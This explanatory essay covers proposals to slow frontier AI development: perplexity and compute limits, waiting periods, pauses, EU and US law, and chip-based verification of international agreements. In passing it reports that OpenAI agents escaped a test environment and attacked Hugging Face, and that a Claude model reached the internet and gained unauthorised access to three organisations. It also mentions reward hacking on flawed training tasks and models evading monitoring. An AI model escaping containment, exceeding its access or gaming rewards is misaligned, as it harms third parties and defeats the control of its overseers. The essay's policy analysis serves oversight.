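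Better training methods weaken a limit on compute but not a limit on perplexity. If a company needs only a tenth of the usual compute to reach a perplexity of 0.70, it could stay under a compute limit but would still reach a perplexity limit set at 0.70. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) reports that a METR employee, speaking personally, thought perplexity was a better measure than compute for this reason.

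But perplexity can't by itself express OpenAI's principle of limiting superintelligence "relative to people". *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) found that people were worse at this task than even small models of the time, which could hardly do anything else well, so human perplexity isn't a useful reference point. Someone would have to work out separately how far ahead of people a model with a given perplexity is, and that relationship changes whenever companies improve the later stages of training.

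Zvi Mowshowitz observes on his blog, Don't Worry About the Vase, that pretraining scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later training and from teaching models to reason at length. If companies had agreed in 2023 not to go much below GPT-4's perplexity, they could have kept the agreement and still built almost everything OpenAI released up to late 2025. Since then, pretraining has improved sharply again. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that some of the earlier plateau was measurement error, because OpenAI tested the models on little text and changed how it divided text into fragments.

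### Anthropic's reply

On 4 December, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed OpenAI's disclosure and published Anthropic's own loss curve. But *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the two companies measure loss on different data and in different units, so outsiders can compare the shapes of the curves but not their heights. A limit of 0.70 set for OpenAI therefore couldn't be applied to Anthropic. An independent body could make the figures comparable by testing every company's models on the same secret text and measuring loss per character instead of per token.

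凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) sets out three objections from Kaplan that a common test would not remove. One is that loss does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, the reward-based part of later training. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss set between the two would have stopped the weaker model and allowed the stronger one.

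Companies could also cheat easily. Developers usually want their models to score well on tests, but a limit on perplexity would give them a reason to score badly. A developer could train its model to predict the test text poorly without making it any less capable. For instance, it might leave the kinds of writing it expected in the test out of the training data.

Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce misaligned models. If a practice task has a flaw, a model can earn its reward by exploiting the flaw, and training then reinforces that behavior. Anthropic has thousands of such tasks, and says there is evidence that flawed ones contributed to some of the recent incidents. If Kaplan is right, a limit on perplexity could make AI more dangerous while slowing its development.

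At least the first objection has independent support. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that capabilities began improving faster at roughly the same time as reasoning models rose and the focus on reinforcement learning grew. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* studied downloadable models. Among those with the same perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as it did at the frontier of downloadable models, with an uncertainty range of 35% to 75%. If leading companies followed the same pattern, gains that now take a year would take about 23 months under a limit on perplexity. Ivanov regards this slowdown as the most that such a limit could achieve, and is unsure that the pattern would hold once later training became the only legal way to improve.

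Pachocki and Kaplan disagree less than the headlines suggest. Pachocki asked for limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", and Kaplan wants to keep tracking loss alongside a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. These additions are closer to what people fear but harder to measure. For example, METR and Anthropic examined the same models and disagreed about whether the models had crossed a threshold for automated research.

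| Limit | When a developer knows the figure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for one training run | Before training | Better methods get more from the same compute |
| Compute for all AI research | Continuously | Inspectors must separate research from other work |
| Perplexity | After pretraining, with forecasts beforehand | Misses later training, and companies can distort it |
| Capability of the finished model | After training | Experts dispute the results |
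| Waiting before a model does AI research | From the day training ends | Older models can keep working |

### Waiting periods

A waiting period limits how a company uses a new model rather than the model's capability. In November, Amodei suggested a law that would bar a company, for 60 to 90 days, from using a significantly more capable frontier model to improve future ones. A government agency could extend the wait substantially. Anthropic has begun with a shorter version as an experiment. It will not use a model that advances the frontier for research into more capable AI until 14 days after training ends. It could lengthen this wait over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026).

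How much a wait slows progress depends on how long it takes to develop each generation of models. The following figures assume that the wait can't overlap with any other useful work, so that every day of waiting adds a full day to the cycle:

| Development cycle without a wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 12% longer | 50% longer | 75% longer |
| 30 days | 47% longer | 200% longer | 300% longer |

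A waiting period of fixed length has a bigger effect as AI speeds up its own development, unlike a limit on compute, which gets weaker as methods improve. Suppose the first cycle takes 120 days and each later one takes a third less time than the one before, because the new model helps. Six generations would take about 328 days without a wait, 412 with a 14-day wait after each, and 868 with a 90-day wait. Even if AI could design its successor in an afternoon, a 90-day wait would allow only about four generations a year.

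During a waiting period, researchers could still work with the previous model, prepare data or plan the next training run. If the new model makes research 50% faster than the old one did, two weeks with the old model accomplish as much as nine or ten days with the new one, so a 14-day wait sets research back by fewer than five days. A 90-day wait sets it back by 30. The full delay in the table applies only when research depends almost entirely on the newest model. A waiting period therefore delays companies little now, but much more as they get close to full recursive self-improvement, when they would be most tempted to break it.

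Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports estimates from the AI Futures Project's model. Its two milestones are AI that fully automates AI research and, later, AI that can do nearly all office work:

| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
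| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are the middle values of very wide ranges. The estimates for the longer wait also assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Amodei's wording covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could release ten modest upgrades and argue that none of them triggered the wait. A rule could prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that was held for the full wait.

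### Voluntary pauses

Companies have also paused training without being legally required to. OpenAI says its pause in September came "at a real competitive cost". Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. OpenAI's pauses followed its own accidents, while Anthropic presents its delay as a first step towards the limits it wants for everyone.

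A six-week delay in pretraining probably has less effect than a 14-day wait. Lifland estimates that it sets the company back only two or three days, because other research continues and the next training run will benefit from the results. The group thinks its model slightly underestimates this setback. OpenAI's pause in September may have had more effect per day because it also halted testing, but nobody outside the company can say how much research continued during the pause.

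Investors don't seem to have minded Amodei's announcement. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after it, although AI stocks had fallen after the September calls for a slowdown. Shareholders may have come to value caution, but it is at least as likely that they thought six weeks was too short to matter.

### What the time is for

Amodei thought a pause in AI development made little sense when campaigners first called for one in 2023. Models then couldn't act coherently on their own or deceive anyone very well, so researchers could learn little from them about controlling systems that can. He compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can study, and he believes an extra year or two of alignment work before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.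 The public would also have more time to decide how it wants people to use AI.

This argument works only if companies spend the time on safety. A 14-day waiting period stops a new model from improving its successor, but doesn't make anyone test the model during that time. Pachocki's proposal is better in this respect, because companies could not pass a limit until they had achieved something specific. It is also more open-ended, since a reliable replacement for monitoring written reasoning might take ten years to develop.

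How much time is enough depends on how hard the problem is. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, describes Amodei as believing that running a company extremely well, with moderate caution, can make the risks acceptable. Mowshowitz grants that safeguards solve most problems with current systems, but doubts that this will hold for superintelligence. A year could be plenty if alignment mainly takes careful engineering, but even Amodei's two years could bring little progress if it needs scientific ideas that nobody has had yet. Lifland expects that many years of slowdown will be needed, longer than America's lead over China, and so considers an international agreement necessary.

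On either view, the measures companies have adopted are far too small. The AI Futures Project expects Anthropic's 14-day wait to gain weeks, while Amodei says he wants a year or more.

### The case for stopping

The Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) makes this complaint most forcefully in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He supposes that, once recursive self-improvement takes off, Anthropic will lose the ability to stop its own AI after six more generations of Claude. A 14-day wait for each generation would then delay that point by 6 × 14 = 84 days, assuming no progress during the waits. He considers even this estimate generous because there may be fewer than six generations left. In the autumn, he had compared the AI race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's plan to slowing down to 50. After reading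 the new essay, he thought 85 would have been more accurate, and he advises stopping the car.

Häggström wants Anthropic to stop even if its competitors don't, a position its supporters call SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". He thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should unconditionally take every chance to delay doing so. Amodei, by contrast, will adopt the longer waits only if rivals must do the same.

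The moral principle is hard to reject if Häggström is right about the danger. It's less clear how much delay one company would cause by stopping alone. If the next company is two months behind, it reaches the same point two months later, and may also hire the first company's researchers. Most of the benefit would have to come from the second half of the slogan. If a company worth more than a trillion dollars shut down its research out of fear, that would be far better evidence of danger than another essay, and could persuade governments to act. But the company could do this only once, and if governments didn't act, the research would be left to less cautious companies.

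Lifland makes a more conditional proposal, that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the pause to negotiate a slowdown with China. If China seems determined to race regardless, he proposes that American companies resume, but go only as fast as they must to avoid losing. Amodei rejects any pause because he believes that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that the benefits are too great, and that companies can build it safely.

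### The case against slowing down

Some people object to any slowdown, partly because it would delay AI's benefits. Amodei himself thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of an illness that doctors learned to cure a few years later. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.7% of everyone alive. Even on the very optimistic assumption that AI would prevent all these deaths as soon as it arrived, a year's delay would save more lives than it lost, counting only people alive now, if it cut the chance of AI killing everyone by more than 0.7 percentage points. If AI would prevent only a tenth of the deaths, a cut of 0.07 points would be enough. For anyone who puts the danger near the 10% that several AI researchers and executives have given, the loss of life from a year's delay is therefore not a decisive objection, as long as the delay modestly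 reduces the risk.

Opponents of a slowdown have better reasons to doubt that it would make that difference. A limit that binds only careful companies lets careless ones catch up. Companies could also keep buying chips during a slowdown, so capabilities would jump when it ended instead of rising gradually. Leading models are also useful for defence. Brockman has described a limited period in which they can help people repair important computer systems before the ability to attack those systems becomes widespread. If only the leading developers slowed down, defenders would have less of a head start.

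OpenAI wants limits, but it also argues that competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. If a few companies agreed on a limit among themselves, that limit could protect their position for years. This concern is close to David Sacks's charge of regulatory capture.

These objections are much stronger against some limits than others. A waiting period restricts only research into more capable AI, so a company could still use a new model immediately to find and repair security flaws. It also doesn't stop smaller competitors from catching up. A ceiling on capability would delay defensive uses along with all other uses, and no one could move past it until the slowest safety research, or the least cooperative developer, had caught up.

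## Laws with penalties

Amodei will accept a long waiting period only if his rivals have to accept one too. Law appeals to a company that wants to be careful mainly because it binds the company's rivals as well. Precautions still take time and money, but the company doesn't fall behind by taking them if everyone else must do the same.

This works only if rivals obey, and they have a reason not to whenever breaking the law pays. Suppose a breach earns a company G, and regulators have a probability q of catching it and imposing a fine F. The fine deters the company if:

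q × F > G

For a large company, the biggest fine under the European Union's AI Act is 3% of worldwide annual sales, or about 11 days' sales. If regulators punish half of all breaches, the expected fine is five and a half days' sales. Suppose skipping a safety test lets a company release a model a month early and sell 20% more that month. It gains six days' sales before costs, slightly more than the expected fine. If regulators punished 80% of breaches, the expected fine would be nearly nine days' sales, and the company would lose money by skipping the test.

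The EU bases the fine on a company's sales in the previous financial year, so fast-growing companies pay a smaller share of their current sales. If a company's sales have tripled since then, the maximum fine is less than four days of current sales.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the most capable models, which could cause large-scale harm. Article 51 presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer must notify the Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The developer can then argue that its model is less capable than its training compute suggests.

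The Commission can also add a model below the threshold, and it must revise the threshold when changes in technology make this necessary. These powers matter because any fixed threshold becomes less reliable as methods improve. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call compute an "imperfect proxy" for capabilities.

Article 55 requires developers of these models to:

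- test them with up-to-date methods, including attempts to make them misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks from the models' development
- report serious incidents without undue delay
- protect the models and the computers that hold them

"Assess and reduce" leaves a lot open, so the EU has a more detailed code of practice. A company that signs the code can use it to show that it complies with the law. A company that doesn't sign has to persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate. Meta refused to sign, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

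Pistillo explains in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (2025) that signatories may continue developing or using a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. They must also consider whether the model could automate AI research. The company still makes the first judgement, as it does under a voluntary framework, but a regulator can now check that judgement.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and examine the model. Under Article 93, it can ask a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can fine a company that refuses. Article 101 caps the fine at 3% of worldwide turnover, or at €15 million for companies with turnover below €500 million. A company can respond before the Commission fines it, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

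Withdrawal could cost a company more than a fine. A company that makes a fifth of its sales in the EU would lose about 12 days of worldwide sales if it had to withdraw all its models there for two months. But the Commission might hesitate to order a withdrawal, because European customers would lose access to the models.

The chance of detection depends heavily on staff. The Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, has 140 staff, 40 of whom work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The 60 outside experts on the AI Scientific Panel help them, and held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping control. Company employees can also report violations through a secure online tool, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The tool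 may help detection more than hiring another dozen officials would, because only insiders can see some breaches.

### Whether the Act covers testing

Last summer's incidents are the first test of the Commission's new powers. Besides OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Constantin reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026) that both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. It asked, among other things, whether the companies run their models in environments the models cannot escape.

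On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them in December or January. In *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026), Stanciuc quotes a Commission spokesperson who said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies.

Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers these incidents. It does not apply to research, testing or development before a company puts a model on the market or into service. A separate exemption covers models that a company builds and uses solely for scientific research. OpenAI's agents escaped from a closed test environment, so the testing exemption seems to apply.

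However, Article 55 explicitly covers risks from a model's development. The law firm Freshfields explains that developers must assess risks along a model's entire lifecycle, which the Commission defines as beginning with the first large pretraining run. This requirement would have little effect if everything before release were exempt. One way to reconcile the two rules is to read the duties as applying once a company sells a model in Europe, and then also covering how the company developed it. On that reading, the Commission would have a reasonable case if the escaped agents ran on models that OpenAI sells in Europe, but a weak one if they ran on a model it never released.

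Companies also use models internally for months before releasing them. Pistillo argues that a company puts a system into service when it starts using it for its own work, so the exemption for testing ends at that point. The exemption for scientific research is narrow too, and arguably doesn't cover research aimed at a product. The Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) similarly says that an exception for purely internal uses does not apply to models with systemic risk.

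But the relevant definition refers to a company's own use "in the Union", and OpenAI and Anthropic do most of their research in the United States. This could be a serious gap, since recursive self-improvement would happen inside a company, possibly with models that no customer ever uses.

OpenAI also has an argument about timing, because its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, a few weeks before the Commission could impose fines, although the duties themselves had applied for almost a year. The Commission can fine a company for giving it incomplete or misleading information, which may be easier to penalise than the original breach.

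### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, are mainly transparency laws. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, report on new frontier models, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. New York's legislature originally passed a stricter version that banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and allowed fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought the law much closer to California's.

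| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Above 10²⁵ FLOP, or the Commission's decision | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | Above 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Company size | Any | Full duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Must the company reduce risks? | Yes | Only as its own framework promises | Only as its own framework promises |
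| Incident reports | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The threshold in California's SB 53 already looks too high, since most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below it. Anthropic still has to publish a framework if it has trained even one model above the threshold, but the law would not require release reports for the smaller models. Anthropic publishes those reports anyway, but a less forthcoming company might not.

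The penalties are even weaker. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is about ten minutes' sales. Fines for several violations could add up, and a finding against the company would embarrass it, but a fine of this size can't outweigh the gain from releasing a model a month early. Because the state can punish a company for breaking its own framework, the safest legal strategy is to promise little. Anthropic's thinner second framework, written to comply with SB 53, suggests that companies understand this incentive.

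SB 53 is clearer than the AI Act about internal use. It requires large developers to manage catastrophic risk "resulting from the internal use of" their frontier models (quoted in Pistillo) and to send the state regular summaries of their assessments. But developers have to report a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if it met another of the law's criteria, such as the one for models that deceive their developers.

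### Proposals in Congress

Amodei supported these state laws, along with a similar one in Illinois, because in 2024 and 2025 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take. In June 2026 he argued that transparency alone was no longer enough. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* follows the example of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. Independent testers would check frontier models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block or reverse a release.

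The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* outlines the accompanying proposal from Anthropic. Companies would publish a risk report at least every six months, report serious security incidents within 15 days, and hire an evaluator with no financial ties to them. A rating and assignment system is meant to stop companies from choosing the most lenient evaluator.

By November Amodei had expanded this into five principles for federal law:

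1. **Risk assessment.** Companies would have to assess the dangers of their models, as some state laws already require.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Someone other than the developer would check the models.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to give outsiders the kind of access Anthropic has given METR.
4. **Speed limits.** Waiting periods would prevent full recursive self-improvement.
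5. **Pacing the frontier.** The law would also slow the growth of the most advanced capabilities.

Assessments, audits and evaluators mainly produce information, which is fairly cheap for a company to provide. Speed limits are much more expensive to obey, so they need larger penalties. If a company skipped a 90-day wait, released its next model 90 days earlier and sold 20% more during that time, it would gain 18 days' sales. The EU's maximum fine would not deter it even if regulators caught every breach. A regulator would probably need the power to make the company stop using the model.

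In October, *Politico* published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already in Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Anthropic's bill would not require evaluators to have a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

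By contrast, the manufacturer of a new airliner has to show the FAA that it is safe; the FAA doesn't have to prove that it will crash. The burden of proof matters a great deal in a case like METR's October review, where METR thought the risk was low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. A regulator with an FAA-style rule could have held the models back until Anthropic produced better evidence, but would have had no case under the leaked bill.

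There is a reasonable argument for involving a court, because a government that can block any model could use that power to punish a company it dislikes. Amodei asked in his June essay for protection against political favouritism. But a judge could review the regulator's decision afterwards, or require less than proof of imminent catastrophe.

Authority to test models can also be weak if the tester cannot stop a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a framework that would require the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate models before release. The center could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the center missed its deadline, so a shortage of staff would make the requirement a formality. The institute adds that with only about five frontier companies, government testers might be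 faster and more independent than a new industry of private ones.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. The libertarian magazine *Reason* objected in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). Supporters of a pause may not mind if the ban covers current systems, but companies need a precise list of precursors to know what is illegal. In November Casar made a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. That could be easier to pass, though someone would still have to decide where assistance ends and self-improvement begins.

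### Whether federal law should override the states

A federal law can set a minimum standard that states may exceed, or it can override state laws, which is called preemption. Companies prefer one national rule to fifty different ones. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal those laws.

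Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* said in June that preemption should be "surgical", leaving states free to regulate matters a federal law doesn't cover, such as child safety. The Decoder reports that Anthropic also wanted any federal replacement to be at least as strict as the state laws. When critics objected to the preemption wording in the leaked October bill, Anthropic agreed that the wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

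A strict federal law would be better than a patchwork of state laws, because state penalties are small and few states have the staff to examine a frontier model. A weak federal law that overrode state laws could be worse than no federal law, because it would also stop California or New York from strengthening their rules after the next incident.

### Using laws that already exist

Regulators can act without waiting for Congress. In October, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. The agency asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic said the inquiry could be expensive and could change how it designs its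 models, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. If a company tells customers that it tests every model and then doesn't, the false promise could be illegal, so some voluntary commitments may be more binding than they look. But the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception. It obtains an order, and can seek fines if the company breaks it. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 over violations of a 2012 privacy order.

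On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the *Los Angeles Times* reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). If the state wins, other developers will have to consider which safeguards a court would regard as adequate, even though no legislature has defined the standard. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot", which may help the state show that later incidents were foreseeable but is weaker evidence that this one was.

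A judge in a lawsuit can examine what went wrong, whereas a legislator has to guess in advance. But lawsuits come after the harm. A company can't pay for a disaster that costs more than it owns, so the prospect of a lawsuit deters it least from the largest risks. Rules that apply before release are most valuable for these risks.

### Antitrust law and agreed slowdowns

The Sherman Act, an existing law, hinders restraint in AI development because it prohibits competitors from making agreements that restrain trade. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) considers a scheme in which AI companies would tell one another when a model failed a safety test and all pause until they had fixed the problem. This could be the most useful form of cooperation available, but a court could easily see it as an agreement to restrict output, which is a classic cartel practice.

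Courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as illegal without asking whether they had benefits. They judge most others by weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. Courts might allow an agreement to pause on that basis, but a company can't be sure, and fear of a lawsuit may be enough to stop it from trying. OpenAI and Anthropic did test each other's models in 2025, but only models already released. Felstead suggests that antitrust worries may have been one reason for that limit.

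Congress has already relaxed these rules for other purposes. One law treats joint research projects more leniently, but excludes agreements to restrict output. Felstead proposes amending it to allow restrictions that demonstrably reduce risk, with time limits and outside review. Another law lets companies share information about cybersecurity threats, and Congress could extend that exemption to dangers from frontier AI. Without a new law, the Justice Department and the FTC could replace the guidelines on collaboration that they withdrew in December 2024, or the companies could ask the Justice Department to review a particular plan in advance.

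A narrow antitrust exemption for sharing safety information seems easy to defend, because rivals who learn about one another's accidents can still compete. An exemption for agreements to slow development is riskier, since companies might delay new models when doing so was profitable and describe the reason as safety. A public body should therefore approve what triggers a delay and when it ends. Companies wouldn't need an agreement with one another if Congress limited the pace of development by law. They can lobby for such a limit together, because American courts generally protect joint lobbying from antitrust claims.

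### Capture, delay and relocation

David Sacks has charged that the leading companies want regulation for their own benefit. One possible meaning is that they want rules so expensive that smaller rivals can't compete. The state laws mostly avoid this by exempting companies with less than $500 million in revenue from the main duties, and the EU's compute threshold leaves out most small developers. A start-up that trained a very large model would still have to comply in Europe, but it would also be one of the developers regulators most need to watch.

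The companies might instead want rules so weak that they barely have to change anything. The leaked bill makes this the more worrying possibility, because Anthropic publicly favours strict regulation but circulated a draft that would have made it hard to block its own models. Anthropic may have acted in good faith, since companies know a lot about AI that legislators need to know, and a modest bill may have a better chance of passing. But Congress should get similar detail from people with nothing to gain, and regulators, not the companies, should choose the evaluators.

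Another objection is that legislatures are too slow. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. The Commission gained the power to fine developers of those models more than five years later. Amodei worried in June that even the latest government action was at least a year behind the technology. He also acknowledges that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions, so a law passed too early can impose pointless paperwork and miss the real danger.

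Legislators can reduce the delay by fixing a duty in law and letting an agency update the numbers, as the EU has done with its compute threshold. A waiting period needs even less updating. The agency can still move too slowly or loosen a rule under pressure, but an imperfect law that it can adjust seems better than starting a five-year process after a disaster.

Companies may also threaten to move abroad. The AI Act mostly counters this threat by applying to anyone who sells in the EU, wherever they are based, so a company could escape it only by giving up the EU market. A company could still keep its newest models out of the EU. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its models from the EU, citing unpredictable regulation. If a company did its riskiest research elsewhere and sold only older models in Europe, the Commission would have little power over it.

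The United States has much more leverage because the leading companies' researchers and many of their data centres are there, and it controls exports of the most advanced chips. A developer that wanted to escape American law would have to rebuild much of its business abroad and might still need American permission to buy chips. The AI Futures Project suggests in *How to pace the US frontier* that it may be good to start with domestic regulation instead of waiting for international coordination. But a strict American law would do little to slow developers in China who don't depend on American customers, and this would matter more the longer the law made developers wait.

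## Agreements between states and how to verify them

A strict Chinese law, like an American one, would cover only the country's own developers. Beijing could make them wait 90 days between models, but it couldn't make OpenAI or Google wait. Wagman (2026) points out in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that Chinese leaders would have every reason to stop restraining their companies if they believed American labs were secretly advancing. A national rule still reduces the danger from that nation's own labs, so Fauchet is too harsh in calling guardrails that other countries don't share "symbolic at best". But such a rule gives neither government a way to find out what the other is doing.

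A state is harder to monitor than a company because it can hide a project from its own public, order its spies to tamper with an inspector's equipment, and imprison anyone who reveals it.

### Why an agreement would start with chips

Developers need data, algorithms and computing power. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and send abroad, as are trained models. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that chips give governments a better hold on AI because they have four useful features:

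- **Detectable.** Large-scale training takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that uses a lot of electricity.
- **Excludable.** A supplier can refuse to deliver a chip, but nobody can take back a published algorithm.
- **Quantifiable.** Inspectors can count chips and work out how much calculation they can do.
- **Made by few suppliers.** A handful of companies dominate the main steps of production. Only one, ASML in the Netherlands, sells the machines that print the finest circuits.

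Larger training runs are easier to detect. An H100, Nvidia's best chip in 2023, performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training and draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 100,000 of these chips 29 days and draw about as much power as 100,000 American homes. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take 1,000 chips the same time and draw about as much power as a large office building. A government would struggle to hide the larger site, but the smaller one would fit in an ordinary warehouse.

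Chips are a good basis for an agreement only while dangerous AI needs a lot of them. Sastry and colleagues warn that better algorithms will weaken this approach, and that some narrow models could be dangerous even with little computing power.

### What inspectors could check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that a country's declared computing was what the country says it was, and that the country isn't doing undeclared large-scale computing in either known or secret data centres.

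A chip register helps with the second job. It would record the owner and location of every advanced chip, and a gap between the number of chips made and the number located would be a warning. Few companies make these chips, so governments could start a register for new ones fairly quickly. But a register can't show how chips are used, and it would miss many old ones. Shavit (2023) noted in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips, some of which governments might never locate. Companies have sold millions more since then.

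Governments can already use satellites to look for secret sites without anyone's permission. The images can show new substations and cooling equipment, but not whether a data centre is training a model or answering customers' questions. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement to stronger methods.

Inspectors inside a data centre could compare the chips with the register and measure the chips' electricity use. From that, they could estimate the total computation and check whether the declared work accounts for all of it. However, even a small error could hide a large training run. Over a year, 100,000 H100s could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If the estimate were 5% too low, the owner could hide a training run of 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, six times the EU's threshold for models with systemic risk. The method isn't ready, partly because engineers can't yet accurately predict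 how much power a given job should use.

#### Training records

Shavit's proposal is more precise, because it would show which models the chips had trained:

1. Each chip occasionally records a fingerprint of the part of the model in its memory. Nobody can reconstruct the model from the fingerprint.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
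3. Inspectors choose chips at random and ask for the transcript that matches each fingerprint.
4. The inspectors and the developer securely repeat parts of the training, to confirm that the transcript really leads to that model. They can then check whether the run broke any rules.

Inspectors would need to examine only a small sample of chips. If an illegal training run used 5% of a country's registered chips, a random sample of 60 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. If it used 1%, inspectors would need a sample of about 300 for the same chance of detection. But no sample can include a chip that inspectors don't know about, so Shavit's method also needs a good register.

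Shavit's design also misses small training runs and can't stop anyone from copying an existing model. Shavit acknowledged that it had unsolved problems. One was how to detect data and code designed to fool a check that repeats only part of the training, and Baker and colleagues still listed this problem as unsolved two years later.

#### Hardware that monitors itself

Security features built into a chip can log its activity. Baker and colleagues think this could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, and some versions are already common. But one side has to trust the other side's chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in a chip designed for the Chinese market, which Nvidia denied. American officials would be at least as suspicious of a chip from Huawei.

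Separate devices that both countries had examined could avoid part of this problem. One such device, a network tap, would intercept the data that chips exchange and check it against the declared work. Chips exchange far more data when training a large model than when running a finished one, so the traffic helps distinguish the two. It may become less informative as companies do more reinforcement learning, because chips spend much of that training running the model to produce answers. Engineers could add some taps to existing chips, but the strongest versions need redesigned hardware.

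Hardware can enforce rules as well as monitor compliance. Sastry and colleagues discuss limiting how many chips can work together and requiring several parties' consent before a risky training run can start. If only one of two rival governments could switch chips off, the other would be buying data centres that its rival could disable.

#### People

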